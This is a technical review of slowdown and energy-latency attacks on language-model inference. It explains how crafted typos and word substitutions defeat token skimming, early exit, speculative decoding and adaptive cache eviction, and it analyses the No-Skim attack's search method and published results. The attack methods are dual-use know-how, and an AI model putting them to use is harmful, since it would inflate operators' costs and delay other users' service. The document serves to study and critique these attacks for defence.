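# Denial-of-service and energy-cost attacks on accelerated language-model inference

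## Why the cost of running a model can depend on its input

In a slowdown attack, someone crafts an input that makes a machine-learning model use more computation, time or energy than it would on ordinary input. The answer may still be correct, but the attack harms availability, which is the service's ability to respond in reasonable time and at a cost its operator can afford. Language models, which classify, translate and generate text, are attractive targets because they are expensive to run and because operators have adopted many methods to reduce that expense. Some of these methods save work only on inputs that seem easy. They drop words partway through the computation, stop the computation early, or have a small model draft text for a large one to check. An input that looks ordinary to a reader can still fail the test for easiness, and the method then saves no work.

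These attacks have several names, including energy-latency, sponge and efficiency-degradation attacks. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys them and classes them as a specialised kind of algorithmic-complexity denial of service. A conventional denial-of-service attack floods a server with traffic, but here a single well-formed request of normal size triggers far more computation than its size suggests, so filters that count requests or measure their length tend to miss it.

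### Tokens, layers and the two phases of a request

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It turns every token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of steps called layers. Within a layer, attention combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token separately. Feed-forward computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while attention computation grows with the square of that number because attention compares tokens in pairs. Removing half the tokens after some layer therefore halves the feed-forward computation in every later layer and cuts the attention comparisons there to a quarter. Researchers usually count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps.

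A model that generates text handles a request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each token in memory, in the KV cache. During decoding, it produces the answer one token at a time. Each token requires another pass through the model's layers, which can't begin until the previous token exists. Gu and colleagues point out that, with the cache, the cost of a decoding step grows roughly in line with the length of the text so far, and that moving data through memory often matters more than arithmetic. The cost of a request is therefore the cost of prefill plus the number of output tokens times the average cost per output token. Models that only label a text, such as the BERT classifiers in many early experiments, need a single pass and have no decoding phase.

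### Fixed and input-adaptive savings

Even without acceleration, a long prompt takes more computation than a short one. But for given prompt and answer lengths, an ordinary model performs essentially the same arithmetic whatever the words are. This remains true under optimisations that reduce the work by the same amount on every input. *Adversarial Efficiency Degradation for Vision Transformer by Exploiting Input-adaptive Optimization* (Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2026) gives two common examples: weight pruning, which deletes some of the model's parameters so that no prompt can restore them, and quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits.

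Input-adaptive acceleration uses less computation on some inputs than on others. The same technique can be fixed or adaptive, depending on the rule that allocates the work. Quantisation, for example, has a dynamic variant that chooses precision as the model runs, and Gu and colleagues record an attack that forces it into its high-precision mode. Token skimming, which drops tokens between layers, also comes in both forms. In *No-Skim*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) contrast early schemes that kept a fixed share of tokens in every text with later ones such as Transkimmer, which attaches a small network to each layer to predict which tokens to keep. Designers moved to adaptive schemes largely because the fixed ones handled the variety of real sentences poorly.

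An adaptive rule computes signals from the input, such as attention weights, confidence scores or the output of a small predictor, and uses them to set how much work the model does. Goyal and colleagues write the rule as π(x) = Φ(g(x)), where g(x) is the set of signals computed from the input x, and Φ converts them into π(x), the pattern of kept and skipped computation. The signals usually vary smoothly with the model's internal representation of the input, so an attacker can work out which small changes would make the model skip less computation or stop later. Attackers have long used the same approach to make classifiers choose wrong labels. If a rule keeps every token that scores above 0.5, for example, replacing one word might raise a dozen neighbouring tokens from 0.45 to 0.55. All the later layers would then have to process those tokens, even if the final answer stayed the same.

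In speculative decoding, a fast drafter model proposes several tokens, and the large target model checks them in one pass. The saving depends on how often the two models agree. The prompt influences that agreement, so the saving varies with the input even though the method has no explicit test for whether an input is easy.

### From hash tables to sponge examples

Attacks that exploit input-dependent running time are older than neural networks of this kind. *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks* (Crosby and Wallach, 2003) describes such attacks on hash tables, which file each entry into one of many buckets according to a number that a hash function computes from the entry. Inserting n entries takes time proportional to n if they spread evenly across the buckets, but the total time grows with n² if they all land in one bucket, because the program must compare each new entry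 with every earlier one. Random entries almost never all land in one bucket, but an attacker who knows the hash function can choose entries that do.

For one version of the programming language Perl, half an hour of computing yielded 46 short strings that all hashed to zero. Joining any three of them produced another string that hashed to zero, which gave about 97,000 colliding inputs. Inserting some 90,000 of these took 6,506 seconds, compared with less than 2 seconds in a later version of Perl with a different hash function. Crosby and Wallach also attacked Bro, a program that watches network traffic for intrusions. Using less bandwidth than a dial-up modem, they made it drop as much as 71% of its traffic. They preferred to fix the problem by having the program pick a hash function at random when it starts, so that outsiders cannot predict collisions. Input-adaptive models have no equally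 simple fix, because they save computation by responding to the content of the input.

Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2020) applied the idea to neural networks in *Sponge Examples* and found two reasons why inputs of the same size can require very different amounts of energy. The first is that text of the same length can be split into different numbers of tokens. The word "Athazagoraphobia" becomes four tokens under a common English vocabulary, a single typing error turns it into seven, and a 16-character string that alternates letters with slashes becomes 16. The second is activation sparsity. Many values inside a network are zero, and some specialised chips skip multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros requires more energy on those chips.

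A genetic algorithm can find inputs that make a model use more energy or time. It starts with a pool of random sentences, measures the energy or time each one takes, and keeps the top tenth. It then makes a new pool by joining the left part of one kept sentence to the right part of another and changing some words at random. For images, a gradient method can also find such inputs by raising activation values across all layers at once.

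The effects differed greatly between tasks. On an English-to-German translation model, 15-character inputs raised GPU energy use from 8.6 to 239 joules, a factor of about 28. On a grammar-judgement task with no decoding phase, inputs of the same length raised it by 11%. Some inputs increased energy use even without a search. On a pronoun-resolution task, random 50-character strings multiplied energy use by 13.5, about half the factor for evolved strings. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character inputs increased the response time from 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds, and the returned translations were thousands of characters long.

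The effect was much weaker on image models. Gu and colleagues cite a later study that measured an energy increase of at most about 3% and could not reproduce the original results. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (2024) presented simpler attacks, based on uniform images, that worked about as well as the original search with a fraction of the computation. The language results are now mainly of historical importance because they established the threat, but most of the increase came from longer token sequences, in the prompt and especially in the output.

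### Dearer tokens and longer answers

Some attacks make a model generate more tokens, while others make each token take more computation. Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, separate attacks on the computation within one pass from attacks on the number of passes, and *AESOP* (2026) makes the same distinction. Attacks that defeat token skimming or early exit, where a model stops at an intermediate layer once a small classifier there is confident enough, increase the computation within a pass. Suppressing the signal that ends an answer increases the number of passes. Speculative decoding slightly blurs this distinction because a failed draft adds passes of the target model without adding any text, so the useful measure there is computation per generated token.

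Jones, Yuan and Maffeis (2026), in *Speedbumps*, a study of attacks on speculative decoding, note that the effects of raising the cost per output token and lengthening the output may multiply. An attack that doubles the cost of each token and another that triples the number of tokens could together raise decoding cost sixfold. The per-token attack also still works when an answer has already reached the operator's length cap and a lengthening attack cannot add more tokens.

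### The limit on the slowdown

For attacks that only cancel a saving, simple arithmetic sets a ceiling. Let C_full be the cost of running the model with the acceleration switched off, and C_acc its average cost on ordinary inputs with the acceleration on. The worst that can happen to a skipping method is that it skips nothing, in which case the input costs C_full. Hence

slowdown ≤ C_full / C_acc = 1 / r,

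where r is the share of the full work that the accelerated model normally does. A model that does 46% of the full work can slow down by at most 1/0.46, or about 2.2 times. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks* (2025) describes the same property from the designer's side: adaptive networks keep their cost between a lower and an upper bound.

The 46% figure comes from Zhang and colleagues' test of a BERT model with Transkimmer on movie reviews, where the model kept 45.8% of the tokens, averaged over its layers. Their strongest attack on this model raised the figure to 67.4%, so the model processed 1.47 times as many tokens as it did without the attack, well short of the ceiling. For short reviews, the token count approximates computation fairly well. In long texts, the quadratic part of attention accounts for more of the computation, so the ceiling in FLOPs is higher than the token ratio.

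Some papers report how much of the saving an attack removes, a figure that can sound more alarming than the slowdown itself. In Goyal, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *MOAT*, an image model needs 4.54 billion FLOPs at full cost, 3.12 billion with token dropping and 3.98 billion under attack. The attack thus removes 0.86 of the 1.42 billion saved, a success rate of 60.6%. The computation itself rises by 28%, and even a perfect attack would raise it by less than half. If A is the share of the saving removed, the conversion is

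slowdown = 1 + A × (1/r − 1).

The formula also implies that the more work an acceleration method saves, the more an attack can slow it down. If a method does only a fifth of the full work, an attack can slow it by up to a factor of five. Gu and colleagues report that GradAuto, an attack on image networks that skip layers or channels, reached this limit on average, restoring all of the FLOPs that the networks had saved.

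Because r is an average, an unusually easy input that normally needs 30% of the full work can be made to need 3.3 times its usual computation, even if the average ceiling is 2.2. Acceleration also adds overhead. The small predictors in a skimming model still run when they drop nothing, and a drafter still runs when the target rejects its proposals. This overhead raises the ceiling to (C_full + overhead) / C_acc, and an attacked model can end up slower than one with no acceleration. Jones and colleagues observed this slowdown in some of their experiments on speculative decoding. Time and energy do not always rise in proportion to FLOPs.

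The ceiling does not apply to attacks that lengthen the output. These are limited only by the maximum length the operator permits, which is how the Azure test could reach a factor of 6,000.

### What the attacker can see

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and its skipping rule, and can compute gradients, which show how each word affects the amount of computation. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine has this access. A gray-box attacker sees only an efficiency figure, such as the share of tokens that remained, which a cloud service might return with its answer. A black-box attacker sees none of this and has to infer the amount of computation from signs such as response time.

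Other authors define attacker types differently. Gu and colleagues define a gray-box attacker as one who knows the architecture but not the exact weights. Shumailov and colleagues add a "blind" attacker, who cannot measure the target at all and must reuse inputs found on another model. In their tests, inputs evolved against one translation model raised its GPU energy use by a factor of about 41, but raised that of three other translators by factors of only 1.8 to 2.8.

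An attack can also require different levels of access at different stages. Jones and colleagues assume the attacker has white-box access to the target model while searching for an adversarial suffix, a short string to append to a document. After that, the attacker only needs to get the victim's system to process the document.

### Who pays

On a phone or sensor, extra computation drains the battery. Rathnasuriya and colleagues cite a test on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ in which an attack on a network that skips some of its computation cut the number of successful runs from roughly 10,000 to 3,576.

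In a data centre, the operator pays first, for electricity or rented GPU time. Providers that charge per query base their prices on average hardware efficiency, as Shumailov and colleagues observed, so they absorb the difference when a query costs more than average. Under other pricing schemes, customers pay some of the extra cost. *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists inflated service fees among the consequences. The attacker need not be a customer. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a news publisher plants a suffix in an article, and a summarisation service pays the extra cost whenever it processes the page.

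An attack on a busy machine also makes other users wait longer, and how much longer depends on how many requests carry the attack. Suppose the operator of the model that normally does 46% of the full work bought just enough hardware for that average. If one request in ten requires the full work, the total load rises by about 12%, which modest spare capacity could absorb. If every request does, the same hardware can serve only 46% of the traffic it was bought for.

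## How token skimming drops words between layers

At each point where a skimming model can drop tokens, it scores the remaining ones or decides directly whether to keep each one, then runs the next layers only on those it keeps. Wording can change the amount of computation if the text itself, rather than a schedule the designer fixes in advance, determines how many tokens the model keeps.

Attention spreads information among tokens, so by the last layers a few tokens contain most of what the classifier needs, and dropping the others does little harm. *PoWER-BERT* (Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues, 2020) measured this in BERT-base, which has 12 layers. The lists of numbers representing different tokens became more alike from one layer to the next. BERT normally classifies a text from the final numbers of a marker token at its start. When the researchers used the numbers from other positions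 instead, accuracy on movie-review sentences fell by only 1.2% on average, from 92.43%.

### Fixed schedules

PoWER-BERT keeps a set number of tokens at each layer. On RTE, the task of judging whether one passage implies another, inputs are padded with blank tokens to a length of 256, and the 12 layers keep, in order, 153, 125, 111, 105, 85, 80, 72, 48, 35, 27, 22 and 5 tokens. Summed over the layers, PoWER-BERT processes 868 tokens, compared with 12 × 256 = 3,072 for plain BERT. The time for a batch of 128 texts fell from 3,993 to 1,189 milliseconds, a factor of 3.4, close to the 3.5-fold reduction in tokens processed.

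The schedule fixes how many tokens are kept, but which ones are kept depends on the text. Each layer has several attention heads, and in each head every token assigns weights, summing to 1, to all the tokens according to how much it draws on them. PoWER-BERT scores a token by the total weight it receives and keeps the highest-scoring tokens. With one schedule on the movie-review sentences, this rule gave 88.3% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for keeping random positions and 85.4% for keeping the start of the text, both of which take the same amount of computation.

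PoWER-BERT learns its schedule during training, through a penalty on the number of tokens kept. Across 11 datasets, it ran 2.0 to 4.5 times as fast as BERT with accuracy losses of about 1% or less, but each target speed required a separately trained model. *Length-Adaptive Transformer* (Kim and Cho, 2020) removed that requirement by training one model on random schedules, in which each layer keeps between 80% and 100% of the tokens it receives. An evolutionary search then finds good schedules for different compute budgets. On three tasks, it found schedules that used 35% to 45% of BERT's FLOPs with no loss of accuracy. The model sets dropped tokens aside and restores them after the last layer, so it can also handle tasks that need an output for every word. Every text still gets the same schedule, and Kim and Cho left open the question of schedules for individual texts.

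A single schedule works poorly when texts vary in length. In *Learned Token Pruning for Transformers*, Kim, Gholami and colleagues (2021) trained the Length-Adaptive Transformer on only the shorter examples of a question-answering task and tested it on the longest quarter. It dropped too many tokens and reached 75.4% accuracy, while their own adaptive method reached 91.8%. They also describe an intermediate design, SpAtten, which sets the schedule by the length of the text, so the amount of computation varies with length but not with wording.

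### Rules that respond to the text

In *TR-BERT*, Ye, Lin and colleagues (2021) found that attention is a poor guide to which tokens matter when a model can keep only a few. They kept 10% of the tokens after the fourth layer and compared two ways of choosing them. Choosing by each token's estimated effect on the model's error scored 31.8 points higher on a question-answering benchmark than choosing by attention. Estimating that effect requires the correct answer, so a deployed model cannot choose tokens this way, but the gap showed how much a better rule could improve the score.

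TR-BERT therefore trains a small policy network to choose. The network acts before the second and sixth layers and gives each token a probability of going on. Tokens that it skips keep their current numbers until the end. Nobody labels which tokens matter, so the network learns by reinforcement: it tries several random sets of choices for a text and shifts its probabilities towards those that earn a higher reward,

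R = log Pr(correct label) − λ × (number of tokens selected),

where λ is the price of keeping a token. The method made BERT 2 to 5 times as fast. In the published examples, the first selection removed words such as "the" and "and", and the second kept words such as "great" and "disappointed" in film reviews. Training is delicate, however. Kim and colleagues tried many settings on GLUE, a standard collection of short-text tasks, and could not get TR-BERT to reach high accuracy.

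Their own method, Learned Token Pruning, returns to attention but replaces the fixed number of survivors with a threshold. The score of token i in layer l, and the rule for keeping it, are

s_l(i) = (1 / Hn) × Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j),  keep token i if s_l(i) > θ_l,

where n is the number of tokens in the layer, H is the number of heads, and A_h(i, j) is the weight that token j gives to token i in head h. Each layer has its own threshold θ_l. A hard cut-off gives training no gradient to follow, so the model first learns with a soft version that shrinks a token's numbers towards zero as its score falls below the threshold. A penalty on surviving tokens pushes the thresholds up. Training then restores the hard cut-off and adjusts the rest of the model to it.

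The attention weights that each token gives out sum to 1, so the scores in a layer also sum to 1. If θ is 0.01, the last layer's initial threshold in training on GLUE, a 50-token text with evenly spread attention gives every token a score of 0.02, and all 50 survive. If five tokens instead receive 80% of the attention, the other 45 average about 0.004, and the layer may keep only those five. The layer can thus pass on ten times as many tokens from one text as from another of the same length. Fewer than 1/θ tokens can exceed the threshold, so at this value the layer always keeps fewer than 100.

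On RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, the method cut FLOPs by a factor of 1.96 on average and 2.10 at best, while losing at most one percentage point of accuracy. Measured throughput rose by up to about the same factor on both a CPU and a GPU.

Transkimmer, by Guan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Transkimmer*, uses neither attention scores nor thresholds on them. A small two-stage network before each layer reads the numbers for every token and decides directly:

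M_i = Activation(MLP(H_i)),  H_{i+1} = Layer_i(Gather(H_i, M_i)).

Here H_i holds the numbers for the tokens that reach layer i, and MLP is the small network. M_i contains a 1 for each token to keep and a 0 for each to drop, and Gather collects the tokens marked 1. Dropped tokens go straight to the final output. During training, the model randomly samples whether to keep each token, using a method that still allows gradients to be estimated, and is penalized in proportion to the average share of tokens kept. It starts with a strong bias towards keeping everything and gradually learns to skim.

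No rule limits how many tokens Transkimmer can keep. The small networks add about 6.5% to BERT's computation.

The best-known figure for Transkimmer, an average speed-up of 10.97 times on GLUE, includes the benefit of discarding padding. The speed-up without padding, 2.81 times, is the better guide because software can leave out padding without any skimming. Kim and colleagues had already warned about comparisons with padded inputs. Earlier studies padded movie-review sentences to 64 tokens when the average length was 26, so removing the padding alone made a model about 2.5 times as fast.

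The unpadded speed-up is also the relevant one for an attack, since it approximately equals the ceiling on the slowdown, 1/r. This ceiling varies by task, from 1.58 on the movie-review sentences to 5.56 on WNLI, a small test of pronoun understanding. It also varies between trained copies of the same design. The copy that Zhang and colleagues attacked had a ceiling of about 2.2 on movie reviews.

### The arithmetic of one layer

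Papers on skimming usually attribute its savings to the quadratic cost of attention, as Zhang and colleagues do. For short texts this explanation is misleading. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) counts the FLOPs in one layer for n tokens and width d, the quantity of numbers that represent each token:

- preparing each token for attention: 6nd²
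- comparing the tokens in pairs: 2n²d
- combining information according to the resulting weights: 2n²d
- transforming the combined result: 2nd²
- the feed-forward network: 16nd²

The total is 24nd² + 4n²d. Only the second term is quadratic in the number of tokens, n, and its ratio to the first is n/(6d).

BERT-base has a width of 768. For a 25-token sentence, about the average in the movie-review data, the first term comes to 353.9 million FLOPs and the second to 1.9 million, or 0.5% of the total. If the layer receives only 10 of the 25 tokens, its cost falls from 355.8 to 141.9 million. The layer then does 39.9% of the work on 40% of the tokens, so nearly all of the saving comes from the linear term. The same calculation for longer texts gives:

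| Tokens in the text | Quadratic share of the layer's FLOPs | Cost if 40% of tokens remain | Slowdown if an attack restores them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5% | 39.9% | 2.5 times |
| 128 | 2.7% | 39.4% | 2.5 times |
| 512 | 10% | 37.6% | 2.7 times |
| 4,096 | 47% | 28.7% | 3.5 times |

Texts in the GLUE tasks that Guan and colleagues used average 11 to 64 tokens, depending on the task, so the quadratic share is below 1.5%. At 512 tokens, the longest input that standard BERT accepts, it is a tenth. *Full Stack Optimization of Transformer Inference* (2023) found nearly the same shares for BERT-base: 3% at 128 tokens, 10% at 512 and, ignoring BERT's input limit, 46% at 4,096. Ye and colleagues noted that savings are almost linear while n is small relative to d.

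The usual claim holds for long documents. The two terms are equal when n = 6d, which is 4,608 tokens at BERT's width and 24,576 in a model of width 4,096 with the same layer design. In a generative model, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so software that skips the other comparisons roughly halves the quadratic term and doubles these crossover lengths.

### Pruning the prompt during prefill

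Generative models often receive prompts of many thousands of tokens, such as reports or code repositories, so both terms offer large savings. *TokenGate* (Patel, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example. The lower layers process the whole prompt as usual. At a chosen layer, a small network scores each token, and the model passes only the K highest-scoring tokens to the layers above. The designer can exempt some tokens from removal, such as those of the user's question. The scores also adjust the attention weights in the upper layers, so ordinary training can improve the choice of tokens.

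In one published example, a model answered a question correctly after keeping 256 of about 5,000 tokens. Across the tests, the first word of the answer arrived 1.4 to 11.3 times as fast, with no loss of accuracy.

This is a fixed budget. If L layers process all N prompt tokens and the remaining M layers process K, the prefill cost, apart from the small scoring network, is about

L × c(N) + M × c(K), where c(n) = 24nd² + 4n²d.

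For a given K, two prompts of the same length require the same amount of computation. An attacker who manipulates the scores could get an important passage dropped and spoil the answer, but could not increase the number of tokens kept beyond K.

FastKV, SlimInfer and GemFilter do not use this training. According to Patel and colleagues, these methods rank tokens by attention at a middle layer and forward only the highest-scoring tokens. *SlimInfer* (2025) calls its pruning dynamic because the model selects tokens during the forward pass. Dynamic selection does not necessarily make the amount of computation variable, since a method can choose different tokens for every prompt and still keep the same number.

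In *Saliency-driven Dynamic Token Pruning for Large Language Models*, Tao, Tang and colleagues (2025) attach small scoring networks to several layers and prune tokens in stages. Removing 65% of the input tokens saved only 33% to 47% of the FLOPs, because the early layers still process most of the tokens.

Some methods can restore tokens they have dropped. *Beyond Efficiency* (2024) describes LazyLLM, which computes cache entries only for the tokens it selects as necessary for the next output token, and which produced the first token 2.34 times as fast on the 2023 model Llama 2. According to *Probe and Skip* (2026), both LazyLLM and SlimInfer recompute pruned tokens during decoding, which slows generation considerably. If the text determines how often a model has to recompute dropped tokens, the amount of computation can depend on the content even when each selection has a fixed size.

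Fixed budgets have practical advantages for a busy service. Kim and colleagues pointed out that adaptive pruning leaves the texts in a batch with different lengths, so simple software wastes computation padding them to match. A fixed K avoids this padding and makes the memory use of the upper layers predictable.

### Evicting entries from the cache

With cache eviction, the model still performs the full prefill computation but discards some of the stored results afterwards, which saves memory and reduces the work in each decoding step. *Forget Without Compromise* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model keeps a chosen subset of the KV cache entries and permanently deletes the rest when the cache exceeds its budget. A long prompt can trigger one large eviction at the end of prefill, and a long answer triggers many more during decoding.

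Most of these methods have a fixed budget, although many are called "adaptive". *RDKV* (2026) describes the standard approach as keeping the top-ranked entries under a fixed token count, which AdaKV, PyramidKV and CAKE distribute unevenly across heads or layers. *ChampionKV* (2026) likewise divides each layer's limited budget among its heads, generally giving more to heads whose strongest attention score is low. The text affects where entries are kept, but not the total number. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Language Model Serving* (2026) also uses "adaptive" to mean allocating budgets across layers and heads.

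A fixed budget limits the resources a request can use, but the answer gets worse when the request needs more context than the budget allows. In *Risk-Controlled KV-Cache Eviction*, Kang, Yun and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest cache with which at most 5% of requests would lose more than 0.10 on a quality scale from 0 to 1. With SnapKV, a fixed-budget method, a Llama model had to keep 75% of its cache to meet that standard on one set of long-document tasks. On another set, with prompts of about 32,000 tokens, even keeping 80% was not enough, and their procedure fell back to the full cache.

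Kang and colleagues also identify two methods that change the total cache budget from request to request. ReFreeKV compares a signal from the input with a threshold to determine how much of the cache to keep. CompilerKV uses properties of the prompt, including how widely attention spreads and how predictable the text is to the model. Both have the same kind of vulnerability as Learned Token Pruning and Transkimmer. A prompt that shifts these signals towards keeping more of the cache would make every later decoding step read more entries.

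## How altered text keeps a skimming model from dropping tokens

Transkimmer keeps or drops each token based on the numbers that represent it, which depend on the wording of the whole sentence. In December 2023, Zhang and colleagues introduced No-Skim, an attack that exploits this dependence by changing a few words or letters so that more tokens reach the later layers. They presented it as a tool for owners to test their own skimming models.

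No-Skim tries to raise the remaining token ratio. For a text x with n tokens, in a model whose L layers process n_1, n_2, …, n_L of them, the ratio is

R(x) = (1/L) × Σ_i (n_i / n).

If a three-layer model receives four tokens and its layers process 4, 3 and 1 of them, R, the average fraction of tokens processed per layer, is (1 + 0.75 + 0.25) / 3, or about 0.67. Transkimmer's training includes a penalty that lowers R by adjusting the model's parameters, while the attacker raises R by changing only the text.

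Altering one word may keep that word in the computation longer. It may also keep neighbouring tokens in, because attention mixes information between tokens before each later decision about which ones to drop.

The tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens, also usually breaks misspellings into extra pieces, and Transkimmer makes a separate keep-or-drop decision for each piece. In an example from Guan and colleagues, "Francia" became two pieces, which the model dropped at layers 4 and 6. Transkimmer's initial bias towards keeping tokens, at odds of about 22,000 to 1, may matter too. The word "the" is very common in training text, but the fragments of a misspelled "the" are rare, so the model may never learn to drop them. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why typos work.

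### The search for a costly text

The attacker wants an altered text x′ that resembles the original and makes R(x′) as large as possible. Words are discrete, so the attacker can't change them by tiny amounts, as an attack on images can with pixels. No-Skim therefore searches for x′ in three steps.

1. It scores every word by how strongly that word seems to affect the remaining token ratio, and ranks the words by score.
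2. For the top-ranked word, it generates a set of candidate changes, some to single characters and some to the whole word.
3. It tries each candidate in the sentence and keeps the one with the highest cost, provided that this beats the sentence as it stood. It then moves on to the next word in the ranking.

The same team had already used a loop of this kind against early exit. *SlowBERT* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) lists the candidate changes: putting a space inside a word, deleting a letter, swapping two neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with a look-alike (such as a zero for an "o") or one beside it on the keyboard, and replacing the word with its nearest neighbour in a table of word meanings. The character changes imitate typing mistakes.

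In an invented example, a review sentence has a ratio of 0.46 and "funny" ranks first. Replacing it with "fnuny" gives 0.50, "fun ny" 0.49 and "amusing" 0.47, so the search keeps "fnuny" and continues from 0.50. The ratio never falls as more words change. But a search that chooses changes one word at a time can miss pairs of changes that work only together, so its best result is a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

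### Scoring words with less and less access

With white-box access, an attacker using No-Skim can compute the gradient of the ratio with respect to each word's embedding. A large gradient suggests that changing the word will change how many tokens survive. One backward pass through the model scores every word. But a gradient is reliable only for very small changes, and replacing a word is a large change, so the attacker still has to run the model on each candidate replacement to measure how many tokens survive.

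The gray-box attacker, who sees only the ratio, can get a similar ranking by masking one word at a time, sending the sentence to the model, and noting how far the ratio moves. This takes one request per word. For a 20-word sentence with five candidates for each of five words, the whole search needs 1 + 20 + 25 = 46 requests.

A black-box attacker does not see the ratio either, and No-Skim substitutes the response time divided by the number of tokens. If each token costs about the same in each layer, the response time is roughly

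T = a + b × L × n × R,

where a is the fixed time for handling any request and b is the time to process one token in one layer. Dividing by n gives a/n + bLR. Among texts with the same number of tokens, the one with the longest time per token therefore has the highest ratio. Counting the tokens requires the model's tokeniser, which is public for BERT and RoBERTa.

This score can mislead when a typo adds tokens. Suppose a 25-token sentence takes 10 milliseconds, or 0.40 milliseconds per token, and half of the total is fixed regardless of length. A misspelling that raises the count to 28 tokens at the same ratio increases the total to 10.6 milliseconds but lowers the time per token to 0.38. The search would reject this change even though the request takes longer. An attacker who only wants to increase processing time would do better to use total time as the score.

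*SlowBERT* used response times to infer the layer at which an early-exit model stopped. It grouped the response times of many texts into clusters and correctly found 12, one for each possible stopping layer. It then identified the stopping layer of a new text with an accuracy close to 1 for the early layers and above 0.85 for the later ones.

Token skimming gives a fainter signal. A 25-token sentence in a 12-layer model can involve up to 300 token-layer steps. The largest increase No-Skim achieved on film reviews, spread over five altered words, was about 13 steps per word, or about 9% of the sentence's normal work. The differences between candidates for a single word are even smaller, and network delays or other users' requests could easily hide them. The attacker can average repeated measurements, but halving the noise takes four times as many requests. Zhang and colleagues do not name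 the hardware they used for their timings, so it is hard to judge how well the method would work against a remote service.

### The measured rise

Zhang and colleagues fitted BERT and RoBERTa with Transkimmer and attacked both on SST-2, where the model judges whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and MRPC, where it judges whether two sentences from the news have the same meaning. The texts average 25 tokens in SST-2 and 53 in MRPC. The attack changed between one and five words, or up to about a fifth of a typical review sentence.

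| Model and task | Ratio before | Ratio after | Rise in ratio | Share of the saving removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2, white-box | 0.458 | 0.674 | 47% | 40% |
| BERT, SST-2, black-box | 0.458 | 0.617 | 35% | 29% |
| RoBERTa, MRPC | 0.514 | 0.754 | 47% | 49% |

The last two columns are derived from the first two. On BERT, the black-box attack produced about three-quarters of the rise that the white-box attack did, so response time was a usable substitute for the ratio in these tests.

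Both ratios rose by 47%, but the attack came closer to the maximum possible rise on RoBERTa. That model already processed more than half of its tokens before the attack, so its ratio could have risen by at most 95%, compared with 118% for BERT. The maximum depends on the trained copy. Guan and colleagues reported that their own RoBERTa model on MRPC needed only about 37% of the full FLOPs, so an attack could increase its computation by a larger percentage.

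These figures contradict the abstract, where Zhang and colleagues write that the attack raises the running cost "by over 145%" in the worst case. A 145% increase would turn a ratio of 0.458 into 1.12, but this ratio cannot exceed 1. The largest rise in their results takes the ratio to about 147% of its original value, which is an increase of 47%, so they apparently reported the new value as if it were the increase.

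Zhang and colleagues make the same mistake with their second measure, the cumulative remaining ratio. Despite its name, it accumulates the share of tokens that the model has dropped by each layer, so it is higher when the model drops tokens earlier, and a lower value means less saving. The shares dropped and remaining add up to 1 at every layer, so the two measures, averaged over the layers, must also add up to about 1, as they do in nearly every published result. The second measure therefore contains no new information. For BERT on SST-2, it should fall from about 0.542 to 0.326, a drop of about 40%, but Zhang and colleagues claim a drop of 60%.

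Later writers have repeated inflated figures for No-Skim. Gu and colleagues state that it raises FLOPs by a factor of 2 to 3, but the original paper reports no measurements of FLOPs or energy. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2025), in *Exploiting Efficiency Vulnerabilities in Dynamic Deep Learning Systems*, show why a token ratio cannot replace such measurements. In their test of a different attack, which makes a translation model write longer output, altering one word raised FLOPs by 46%, response time by 155% and energy by 154%. A 47% rise in the remaining token ratio could likewise mean a larger or smaller rise in running time on a real machine.

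### Extra word pieces

Because R is an average over the tokens of the altered text, it can't show whether the altered text has more tokens than the original. The work depends on both. For short texts, where the quadratic part of attention hardly matters, the slowdown is approximately

(n′ / n) × (R′ / R),

where n′ and R′ belong to the altered text. The first factor would slow down any model, including an ordinary BERT that never drops a token. Only the second represents a loss of skimming.

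For example, an attacker might alter five one-token words in a 25-token sentence with a ratio of 0.458, while the other 20 tokens behave exactly as before. If each altered word remains a single token and survives through every layer, the ratio rises only to 0.57. If each word instead splits into three tokens that all survive, the text grows to 35 tokens and the ratio reaches 0.69.

The measured value, 0.674, lies just below the second figure, so broken words that the model never drops could explain the entire result, even if the model drops unaltered words as early as before. The total work would then be about 2.1 times the original, including a factor of 1.4 that would also affect a model without skimming. But 0.674 could also come from whole-word replacements that stop the model from dropping neighbouring words, with no extra tokens and only 47% more work. The published ratios fit both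 explanations, although these imply different weaknesses and very different amounts of extra work.

Reporting the token counts would settle the matter. *FragToken* (2026) studies models retrained to write their answers in needlessly small tokens. It makes a similar comparison, dividing the number of tokens in an answer by the number the tokeniser would normally use for the same words. For No-Skim, the comparison would have to be with the original sentence, because the normal encoding of a misspelled word is already longer than that of the correct spelling.

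### The missing comparison with random typos

No-Skim compares altered sentences with clean ones, but not with sentences that contain the same number of random changes, so its results do not show how much of the rise comes from the search. If five random typos raised the ratio from 0.458 to 0.62, for example, the search would add little, and ordinary customers who type carelessly would cost more to serve. If the typos left the ratio near 0.47, the search would have found a weakness that ordinary use would seldom reveal.

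A good control would use the same candidate changes as the attack. One version would choose both the words and their changes at random. Another would choose the words at random but still keep the candidate that most increases computation for each, which would show whether ranking the words helps enough to justify the extra requests. Both versions would need to change as many words and add as many tokens as the attack does.

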